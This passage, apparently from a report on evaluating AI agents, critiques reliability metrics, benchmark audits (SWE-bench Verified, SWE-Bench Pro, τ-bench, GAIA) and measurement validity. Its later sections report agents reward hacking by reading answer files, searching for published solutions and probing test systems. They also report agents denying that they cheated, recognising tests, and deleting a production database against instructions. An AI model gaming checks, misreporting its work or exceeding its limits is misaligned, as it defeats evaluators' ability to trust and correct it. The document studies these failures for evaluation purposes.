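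The predictability score is the Brier score alone, since this already reflects both calibration and discrimination. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, and the robustness score is the average of its three metrics. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

Safety has its own score:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm)

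Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. They argue that an agent that causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time does not deserve a high safety score, even if it behaves well otherwise. However, their formula would give this agent 0.99. Reporting safety separately stops good consistency from making up for violations, but readers still have to look at the individual violations to find a disaster.

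The scoring also makes some violations look milder than the judge rated them. The judge rates severity from 0 to 10, and its instructions label scores of 6 to 8 as "high", with exposure of personal data as an example. The metric counts these scores as medium, with half the weight of the worst violations.

Engineers need an agreed definition of failure, a known pattern of demands and fixed operating conditions to estimate the probability that a system will run without failing. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these exists yet for AI agents, and they describe their twelve metrics as a working substitute. None of the metrics gives the probability that an agent will work for a month without failing.

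### Mixed results on the same task

*New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, summarised the preprint's consistency scores as ranging from about 30% to 75%. Those scores came from a faulty formula that gave every task with mixed results a 0, whether the agent had passed four runs out of five or only two. Four readers independently noticed the mistake.

The old scores are still useful because they amount to the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. In Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, they range from 0.31 to 0.77, or from 8 to 20 of the 26 tasks. Even the most consistent agent, which succeeded in 83.1% of its runs, had mixed results on six tasks. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, the least accurate agent listed succeeded only 20.0% of the time but has the highest score, 0.72, because failing the same task five times counts as perfect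 consistency.

The corrected formula has a different problem when there are few runs. If an agent passes a task with probability p and makes K attempts, its expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) / K

An agent that passes half the time at random should score 0 for consistency, but it scores 0.20 on average with five runs and 0.33 with three. The updated τ-bench results for at least two agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, exactly fit three runs of each task and do not fit five. The corrected scores may therefore be too high for the least consistent agents. Princeton University explains that it wanted to describe the observed runs rather than estimate what more runs would show. That is reasonable, but a buyer usually cares about future runs.

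Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action but vary their order. The order can matter even when the final result is right. For example, an agent that processes purchases might sometimes charge a card before checking the stock. If someone interrupts it between the two steps, the customer may pay for an unavailable item. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models can solve a task in more ways.

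### Rephrased requests and failing tools

Rewording requests reduced accuracy more than technical faults did. On average across the tracker's scores, the 15 agents kept 97% of their normal accuracy when tools failed, 95% when formats changed and 86% when requests were reworded. One agent in Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA* lost no accuracy to faults but kept only 70% of its normal accuracy when requests were reworded.

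Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but the two tests were not equally severe. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software tries to recover from each simulated fault before the agent sees it. It makes up to three attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of calls that actually fail is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

An agent that makes ten calls would encounter a fault in only about 19% of its tasks, whereas rephrasing affects every task. The high scores for fault robustness show that agents cope with occasional failures, but not that they would cope if a fifth of their calls failed.

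The rephrased requests are not always equivalent to the originals either. One request for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located became a request for the population of Paris, which removes most of the reasoning. In another example, "three checked bags" became "three bags". That example comes from a stronger setting that the main results don't use, but it shows that GPT-4o can drop a detail that affects the booking. Changes like these could make the measured effect of rephrasing too small or too large, and someone would have to check the new versions by hand to know which.

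Still, a 14% loss matters because customers word their requests differently, and an agent that succeeds only with the benchmark's wording will fail some of them. The drops were larger on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench leaves an agent few valid actions, which limits the effect of a misunderstanding, while a GAIA agent can start an entirely different web search.

### The gap between accuracy and reliability

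Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. In the updated results, the newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were again markedly more accurate than earlier ones, but their reliability improved only slightly on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the update, and the results don't cover models released since.

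Progress on predictability was also uneven. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning they estimated more accurately how often they succeed, but their discrimination on GAIA, or how well they recognised which tasks they would fail, stagnated or worsened. A company needs agents with good discrimination if it wants to send doubtful cases to a person.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on the scale used to compare them. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest-ranked, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, while overall reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the failure rate falls by 70% and the distance from perfect reliability falls by 58%, so reliability lags by much less on this scale than in the charts of raw scores. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the step from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, which favours comparing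 agents by how far they fall short of perfect.

Temperature may also affect the trend. Reasoning models don't let users set it, so the researchers left them at their default settings and ran the others at 0. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so some of their inconsistency may come from randomness that the researchers had switched off in older models.

### Whether the metrics are independent of capability

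The paper describes its metrics as independent of raw accuracy. If they were not, a reliability score would add little to an ordinary benchmark score. As a simple check, the next table uses the tracker's rounded results to show how each score correlates with accuracy across the 15 agents. With so few agents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
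|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Outcome consistency alone | 0.43 |
| Robustness | 0.31 |

In practice, overall reliability is therefore strongly correlated with accuracy. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the metrics are flawed, because developers may improve both together. But some of it results from how the metrics are calculated.

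The clearest case is predictability, where scores can improve simply because accuracy does. An agent that always reports 90% confidence but succeeds 20% of the time has a calibration score of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.35. If its accuracy rises to 80%, the scores improve to 0.90 and 0.83, although its reported confidence still doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail.

A fairer test is whether the agent's ratings are more useful than assuming its average success rate, a, for every task. This assumption gives a Brier score of 1 − a(1 − a). Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* reports an accuracy of 60.3% on the clean τ-bench tasks, so the assumption would score 0.76. The agent's own ratings scored 0.695, so a user who knew its success rate would do better to ignore them. The top-ranked agent in Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the results page for GAIA, succeeded 68.5% of the time. Its ratings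 did contain useful information, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.78 for the assumption.

Outcome consistency has a different link with accuracy. An agent that nearly always passes, or nearly always fails, has little room to vary. For an average success rate a, the average variance between runs of a task can't exceed a(1 − a), so the consistency score can't fall below

(2a − 1)²

This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 20% or 80%, and 0.81 at 95%. The 15 agents roughly follow this pattern. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, has an accuracy of 50.3%. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has a consistency of 0.80, and the four most accurate score between 0.81 and 0.87. The correlation of 0.43 in the table understates the connection because it measures only linear relationships, and this one is U-shaped.

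The preprint divided each task's variance by p̂(1 − p̂) to remove the effect of accuracy. This could not work because p̂(1 − p̂) is already the observed variance of pass/fail results on that task, so the division gave the same value for every task with mixed results. The corrected formula in effect divides by the constant 1/4 instead, which fixes the scale but does not adjust for accuracy.

An adjustment is possible using the average success rate over the whole benchmark:

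adjusted consistency = (score − (2a − 1)²) / (1 − (2a − 1)²)

This adjusted score equals the intraclass correlation that Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues recommend, calculated from the observed runs. The adjustment lowers Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency from 0.76 to 0.63, but GPT-5.2's only from 0.80 to 0.79. Much of Haiku's apparent consistency comes from failing most tasks; it succeeded 20.5% of the time on the clean τ-bench tasks, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*. Like any intraclass correlation, the adjusted score can be near 0 for an excellent agent, so a buyer also needs to know how many tasks the agent passed in every run.

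Robustness is less closely tied to accuracy, but dividing accuracy on the disturbed test by accuracy on the original can hide a large rise in failures. An agent whose accuracy falls from 98% to 93% scores about 0.95, and so does one that falls from 20% to 19%. The first now fails three and a half times as often, while the second fails at almost the same rate. For dependable systems, the change in failure rate would be a better measure.

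Safety depends partly on accuracy because one of the GAIA rules forbids stating false information as fact. A confidently wrong answer can therefore count as both a failed task and a safety violation.

Rabanser and colleagues reply to the broader objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They accept that this is true at 100% accuracy, but point out that current agents are far from it and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They are right, and the metrics can show such differences. This supports using the metrics to compare agents of similar accuracy, but it doesn't make the scores comparable between an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and one that succeeds 80%.

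### Grading errors and leaked answers

The study also compared the 26 clean τ-bench tasks with the original 50. The other 24 have problems such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. Removing them improved predictability for almost every agent but did not reliably improve consistency or robustness. Results for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, from the time of the preprint, show this effect. Princeton University reports the scores on two pages titled *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, one for the original tasks and one for the clean ones.

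| Score | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Calibration | 0.676 | 0.810 |
| Discrimination | 0.623 | 0.747 |
| Brier score | 0.649 | 0.776 |
| Outcome consistency (old formula) | 0.440 | 0.538 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.844 | 0.894 |

The figures fit the explanation that wrong answer keys make agents look overconfident. If the agent was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 84% on all the tasks and 87% on the clean ones, a much smaller difference than the 16-point gap in its pass rate.

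However, the same pattern would appear if the removed tasks were harder. Ambiguous instructions can cause real failures as well as false ones. The rise in discrimination is better evidence of grading errors because it doesn't automatically follow from a higher success rate, though it is uncertain with 26 tasks. The researchers could separate the two explanations by correcting the 24 faulty tasks and regrading the agents' existing work.

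Princeton University warned in its comment to NIST that errors in a benchmark can distort reliability metrics more severely than accuracy. For this agent, accuracy changed slightly more than calibration, by 16 points compared with 13. The warning is still useful because people who correct a score for known grading errors may not think to recalculate the agent's calibration.

On GAIA, an agent could find the right answer in a file stored beside its task or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that copies the answer in every run will look accurate and consistent, and its confidence will be justified. File paths also contained the benchmark's name. For the final version of the study, the researchers removed the answers and the name from the files and blocked the common websites that hosted copies.

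They also found that agents had been failing every task involving a particular spreadsheet format because a software component was missing. These failures were identical in every run, so they would have counted as perfect outcome consistency. Anyone using these metrics needs to check why an agent keeps failing before crediting it with consistency.

### Published criticism

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, praises the study but questions how it combines the metrics. Equal weights may not suit any user. A bank, for example, would care much more about harmful transactions than about steady running costs. The reviewer also asks whether the metrics are correlated, in which case the overall score would count the same quality twice.

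In the tracker's figures, the weights do not have equal effects. Predictability varies by 0.41 between the highest and lowest of the 15 agents, while consistency and robustness each vary by only 0.15. Differences in overall reliability therefore come mostly from predictability, the part most closely tied to accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to choose their own weights and to examine the separate metrics, and the second suggestion is safer.

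The reviewer's other main concerns are the agents' ratings of their own confidence and the use of a language model, GPT-4o, to judge harm. Rabanser and colleagues defend the confidence ratings by replying that people who use leading models through ordinary interfaces can't see the models' internal probabilities, and that a separate judge would add cost and delay. Asking the agent is therefore a realistic test of what most users can do. They offer no similar defence of the safety judge, and list human-checked safety scores as future work. The safety results are the weakest part of the study until someone compares GPT-4o's verdicts with people's.

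They also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover few of the jobs agents do and that another scaffold could give different results. They plan to test tools such as Claude Code. In the study's favour, they chose the metrics before running the experiments, so they could not afterwards pick the ones that made progress look slow.

Rabanser and colleagues' claim to have found early warning signs of real accidents is less convincing. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The researchers argue that tests of harm and prompt robustness could have identified the weakness before release. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the accident after it happened and did not run them on that agent. Measuring agents before release and recording which ones later cause incidents would provide stronger evidence.

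### What a benchmark must support

Rabanser and colleagues had to add most of these measurements to benchmarks that others had built to measure accuracy. The table lists what a benchmark needs to support these measurements. It also shows whether the international network's selection checks and the 18 facets of Cohn and colleagues, both described earlier, cover each requirement.

| Requirement | What depends on it | Network's checks | Cohn's facets |
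|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that restart from the same state | Consistency | No | Partly, under reproducibility |
| Several equivalent wordings of each task | Prompt robustness | No | Partly, under variation |
| Tools and data formats that evaluators can alter | Fault and environment robustness | No | No |
| Explicit rules about forbidden actions | Safety | No | No |
| An answer key with few errors | Predictability above all | No | No |
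| Answers that the agent can't find | All four groups | Partly, under contamination | No |

τ-bench meets the first requirement better than GAIA because its database can return to the same starting state, while nobody can reset the web. It also comes with policy rules, which make violations easier to define. Confidence ratings took only one extra question on either benchmark.

An evaluator can add the wordings and rules later, as this study did, but each addition can introduce mistakes like the one that gave away Paris. Benchmark authors are better placed to write and check the variants once for everyone. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend that benchmarks generate new versions of their tasks and environments, and that evaluators repeat the tests at regular intervals.

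The number of tasks deserves more attention in these tests than in a simple comparison of average scores. GPT-5.2 scored 0.80 for consistency and Haiku scored 0.76 because GPT-5.2's runs agreed on one more task out of 26.

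## Audits of individual benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues could set aside 24 faulty τ-bench tasks only because earlier researchers had checked the full set for errors. In such an audit, people inspect a benchmark piece by piece, often with the help of software. They read items to check that the prompt contains everything a solver needs, give the grader right and wrong answers to see whether it can tell them apart, and read transcripts of agents' runs to see how the agents passed. Audits mainly provide evidence about benchmark reliability, although the cheating they uncover is also a failure of system reliability.

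### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

According to Epoch AI, 93 software developers took part in the expert review that produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Over the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations of the models or flaws in the problems.

The auditors chose the 138 problems that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, did not consistently solve in 64 runs, so the sample was not random. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The problem counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

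| Finding | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the code that the prompt doesn't require | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for extra features that the prompt doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. The tests for those problems evidently accept o3's patches, but some may also accept wrong ones, and an audit that starts from failures won't find them. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues that looked for this opposite fault and found that agents could pass 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch. The two faults push the score in opposite directions, so the average could be roughly right even though many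 individual verdicts are wrong.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the prompt does not explicitly ask for. The parameter appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning, along with roughly which version of Django had introduced it. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Contamination on that scale could account for the rise, but this doesn't prove that the rise came from memory, because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

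To look for more cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. It gave GPT-5 the human fix and 15 turns to draw out any details the other model had memorized. One judge model rated how much new detail appeared in the replies, and a second checked in the strongest cases that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced details of some problems or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a code comment from one project word for word. The models had therefore seen some of the problems in training, but the test does not show how many.

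Epoch AI's earlier review of SWE-bench Verified called the error rate "relatively low" and estimated that 5–10% of the problems, or 25 to 50, were faulty. OpenAI found 82 faulty problems in little more than a quarter of the set. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". When it runs the benchmark, it blocks internet access and deletes the project history that follows each issue, because an agent could read the human fix there. These precautions prevent copying during the test, but a model may still have learned the fixes in training.

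### What had made the benchmark look sound

The next table compares what a careful reader could have learned about SWE-bench Verified from its description with what the audit added.

| Characteristic | What the description offered | What the audit added |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 500 real issues from twelve projects | Little, since the audit looked for faults within items |
| Construction | Three experts reviewed each candidate problem | At least 82 faulty problems got through |
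| Scoring | Hidden tests from the projects themselves | Many tests fit only the maintainers' own fix |
| Contamination | The issues and fixes are public | Models from three companies remembered some of them |

Only the last row contained a warning. Anyone who knew that the fixes were public could have predicted contamination, but the construction and scoring would reasonably have reassured most readers. Three independent reviews per problem is a lot for a benchmark, and tests from working software seem more trustworthy than tests a researcher invents.

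Maintainers write such tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI made this point in its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. A reviewer who reads a test also has to imagine which correct patches it would reject, and this is probably much easier with many rejected patches to look at. The 2026 auditors started from problems on which a strong model had repeatedly failed.

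OpenAI's contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro. In eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited these tasks, using an automatic filter that flagged 286 of them. Software agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

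If 200 tasks are broken, only 72.6% of the benchmark is sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Models can therefore pass some broken tasks, and a high score doesn't show that the tasks were fair. Some tests are so weak that an incomplete fix passes, and a model may guess or remember a requirement that the prompt omits. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the software-assisted review.

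### Agents that do nothing and pass

Audits can also follow a checklist. Zhu and colleagues based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. It has separate parts for task validity (only an agent with the ability being tested can complete the task), outcome validity (only completed tasks pass) and reporting. A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies.

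One check is that evaluators should clear out everything left over from the previous task. KernelBench, which asks for code that runs on graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Authors should also write an automatic solver that completes each task, which proves that the task is possible, and look for odd patterns in trial runs. Easy tasks that agents keep failing may be impossible, and an agent that succeeds only on hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

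Other checks examine the test inputs. For example, a common function in neural networks replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If a grader tests an implementation of this function only on negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. They found that an agent that returns empty replies passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, and that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, without completing any. Incomplete testing raised the measured rate of correct code on KernelBench by 31 percentage points. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, faulty text matching raised scores by 5.2%.

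The researchers ran an experiment to confirm each fault and measure its effect, which studies that only rate documentation do not do. They also used the checklist while improving CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. This is good evidence that the checks find real problems, at least when the people who wrote them apply them.

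The do-nothing agent is probably the most useful of these tests for its cost. It is almost free to run, and any score above zero is credit that an agent can get without doing any work. A score of zero is less informative, because tests that correctly fail an empty submission can still reject correct patches, as the tests for pylint-4551 do.

### Errors that build up across three layers

A benchmark can have several of these faults at once, and Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, tries to estimate their combined effect. He divides the evaluation of an agent into three layers and gives each a validity between 0 and 1:

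- V₁ is how well the tasks represent the ability they are supposed to test.
- V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones.
- V₃ is how closely the grader agrees with an independent human standard.

The total validity is then at most the product:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the three layers lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal in turn, only 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42), even though each loss looks tolerable on its own.

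Multiplying the validities is justified only if failures at different layers are independent. Suppose, as a simplification, that each validity is the share of tasks that a layer handles properly. If the same tasks fail at every layer, all the layers handle 70% of the tasks properly, but if the failures never overlap, that share falls to 25%. The product is therefore an estimate that assumes independence, not an upper limit. Caban calls it a heuristic, not a theorem. The dependence that worries him most arises when models from the same company write the tasks, play the user and grade the result. Their shared biases can make every layer look better than it is, so the true total validity may be lower than the product.

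He then estimates the layers for four benchmarks. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks.

| Benchmark | V₁ | Basis for V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 0.62 | Do-nothing agent passes 38% of airline tasks | 0.88 or 0.80 | Undefined |
| OSWorld | 0.72 | Faulty grading lowers scores by 28% on tasks in the Chrome browser | 1.00 | Undefined |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.59 | Better tests change 41% of the leaderboard | 1.00 | Undefined |
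| WebArena | 0.97 | Scores are off by 1.4–5.2% | 1.00 | Not published |

V₂ has two values for τ-bench, one for speakers of Standard American English and one for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Both come from a study that compared simulated customers with real ones and found that the simulation matched AAVE speakers less well. The other three benchmarks have no simulated users, so their V₂ is 1.

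The V₁ column deserves little trust because its four numbers measure different things. The SWE-bench value is based on the share of leaderboard places that change, which isn't the share of invalid tasks, since a few faulty problems can change many places on a crowded leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues, Caban's source, also give a figure of 24% for SWE-bench Verified, which would raise V₁ from 0.59 to 0.76. In the τ-bench row, V₁ comes from the airline tasks and V₂ from the retail tasks. Caban acknowledges that his source treats the OSWorld and SWE-bench faults as grading errors, which belong to the third layer. The estimates show that the losses can be large, but they are too inconsistent for ranking the four benchmarks.

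The most valuable part of the paper is the third layer, V₃, which Caban leaves empty. He measures V₃ by agreement between raters, but three of the benchmarks have no second rater, only a fixed rule such as a set of tests or a comparison of database states. Such a rule gives the same result every time, even when that result is wrong. His example is a grader that searches for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France and so always accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." He therefore refuses to calculate a total for any of the four.

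A fixed rule can still be compared with people, and Caban cites a study by Gurram that did so on another benchmark.

| Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Text-matching rule and a person | 0.049 |
| Panel of three language models and people | 0.432 |
| One language model and people | 0.567 |
| Two people | 0.835 |

The text-matching rule would give identical grades on every rerun, but it agreed with people barely more often than expected by chance. A fixed rule helps make scores reliable, but a benchmark's description should also include how often people agree with the rule.

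Such comparisons are not routine. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation and related topics, 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban and three language models coded the papers separately and agreed closely on this point (0.834 on a scale similar to kappa). They agreed much less (0.549) on his broader claim that about 80% of the papers omit such measures, report them incompletely or use unsuitable ones. The count of 26 is therefore the more reliable finding, though Caban selected the papers to illustrate particular failures.

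### Cheating and the meaning of a pass

Agents can also exploit a benchmark's faults. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes a task's checks but violates the task's intent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026, includes a benchmark that measures how often 20 models do this. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

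*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a rate of 4.1% with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the models with the lowest rates is therefore uncertain, but noise can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

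Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with a grader. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. An ordinary benchmark might record this as a success if its grader measured only free space.

A pass rate therefore has two parts:

pass rate = share of tasks solved honestly + share passed by cheating

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports results for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with an audit of each transcript. Under the basic instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the pass rate without cheating was 26.1%. Some agents searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from files in the test system.

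The honest share is also an imperfect measure of ability, because an agent that looked up an answer might have solved the task without it. The group's success rate without cheating could be anywhere from 26.1% to 41.5%. Uneven inflation is a larger problem for a buyer. Cheating inflated some models' scores by up to five times and others' not at all, so two models with the same pass rate can differ greatly in what they can do. Buyers also can't use Gray Swan's cheating rates to correct scores on other benchmarks, because the scenarios differ and a run that involves cheating may still fail.

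Telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. With the strictest instructions, Kouremetis's measure of how prone models were to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got passes by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the warnings. The cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test system, so an evaluator who checked only the search history would have overestimated the improvement.

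Audits of this kind can miss many cases of cheating. NIST used software to search its old transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each case, but it warned that the software may have missed others. Kouremetis contrasts his results with NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, another set of cybersecurity tasks. His 37.1% is a share of passes rather than of all runs, but cheated passes still make up about 15% of all runs in his study. Different models, tools and search methods could contribute to the gap.

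Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for reading its transcript. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it. Transcripts don't always show the model's reasons for cheating, however. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that only 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning.

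A more dependable method is to plant exploits whose use software can detect, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does in Terminal-Bench tasks. This avoids relying on human readers or model judges, both of which can be wrong. It measures whether a model will use the planted exploits, though, so the original tasks still need an audit for exploits that nobody planted.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on BrowseComp, in the case Anthropic reported, which MIRI also cites. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 wrote "Hidden tests will check new behavior" while working on django-14725. A model that knows it is being tested might look for the answers, which raises its score, or behave more carefully than it would with a customer, which inflates its safety score. These two cases show that models can recognise tests, but not how much this changes scores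 in general. To measure that, evaluators would have to run the same tasks with and without the clues that it is a test. Reading transcripts would not be enough, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

Even a pass achieved without cheating may not mean that anyone would use the work. The evaluation group METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified and asked whether they would merge patches that the benchmark's grader had passed. The patches came from agent runs by Epoch AI, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them.

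Maintainers may reject a patch even when the grader is right that it fixes the bug. The code can be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or create work for whoever maintains it next. The gap between passing the tests and being merged is therefore partly a question of external validity. Even if the tests correctly establish that the code works, a company that reads the score as the share of issues an agent can handle alone will overestimate the agent.

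The result is more striking because short patches leave less room for bad style. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study. However, maintainers often ask human contributors for changes before accepting a patch. An agent could respond to such requests too, so a patch that a maintainer would reject as it stands may still save work.

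METR's sample covers 95 of the 500 problems, and METR found its pass rates representative. But two of the projects, Sphinx and pytest, were each reviewed by only one maintainer, so their results depend on one person's standards. METR paid a bonus for reviews that other maintainers judged to be high quality, which should discourage careless reviews but can't eliminate differences in maintainers' standards.

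Human judgement at this level of detail is expensive, and using it for every answer would mean giving up automated evaluation. OpenAI made that choice for GDPval, a benchmark whose tasks are written privately by experts and whose answers are graded as a whole by trained reviewers. A cheaper compromise is to have people review a random sample of the automated grader's passes and failures, then report how often they disagree with each.

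### Which benchmarks get an audit

Audits take a lot of skilled time, so researchers audit benchmarks that are famous or already under suspicion. Zhu and colleagues chose from benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed, and SWE-Bench Pro after finding faults in a similarly built benchmark. The finding that seven of ten benchmarks had faulty tasks therefore doesn't show that 70% of benchmarks in general do.

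It's unclear whether audited benchmarks have more or fewer errors than average. Choosing benchmarks that look suspect should make the audited ones worse. But choosing famous ones could make them better, because famous benchmarks often have larger teams and more users who report errors. An obscure benchmark with no known faults may just not have been checked. Selection also affects audits within a benchmark. The 59.4% error rate for SWE-bench Verified comes from problems that a strong model kept failing, so it doesn't apply to all 500.

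Random sampling would fix this with modest effort. An auditor who checks 50 randomly chosen items and finds eight faulty ones would estimate the error rate at 16%, with a standard error of about 5 points. If all 50 are sound, the benchmark's error rate is very likely below about 6%. Auditing a random selection of benchmarks this way would give the first fair estimate of how common such faults are. Auditors would need to see agents' attempts as well as the items, because the experts who reviewed candidate items for SWE-bench Verified in 2024 missed most of the faults that o3's failed attempts later revealed.
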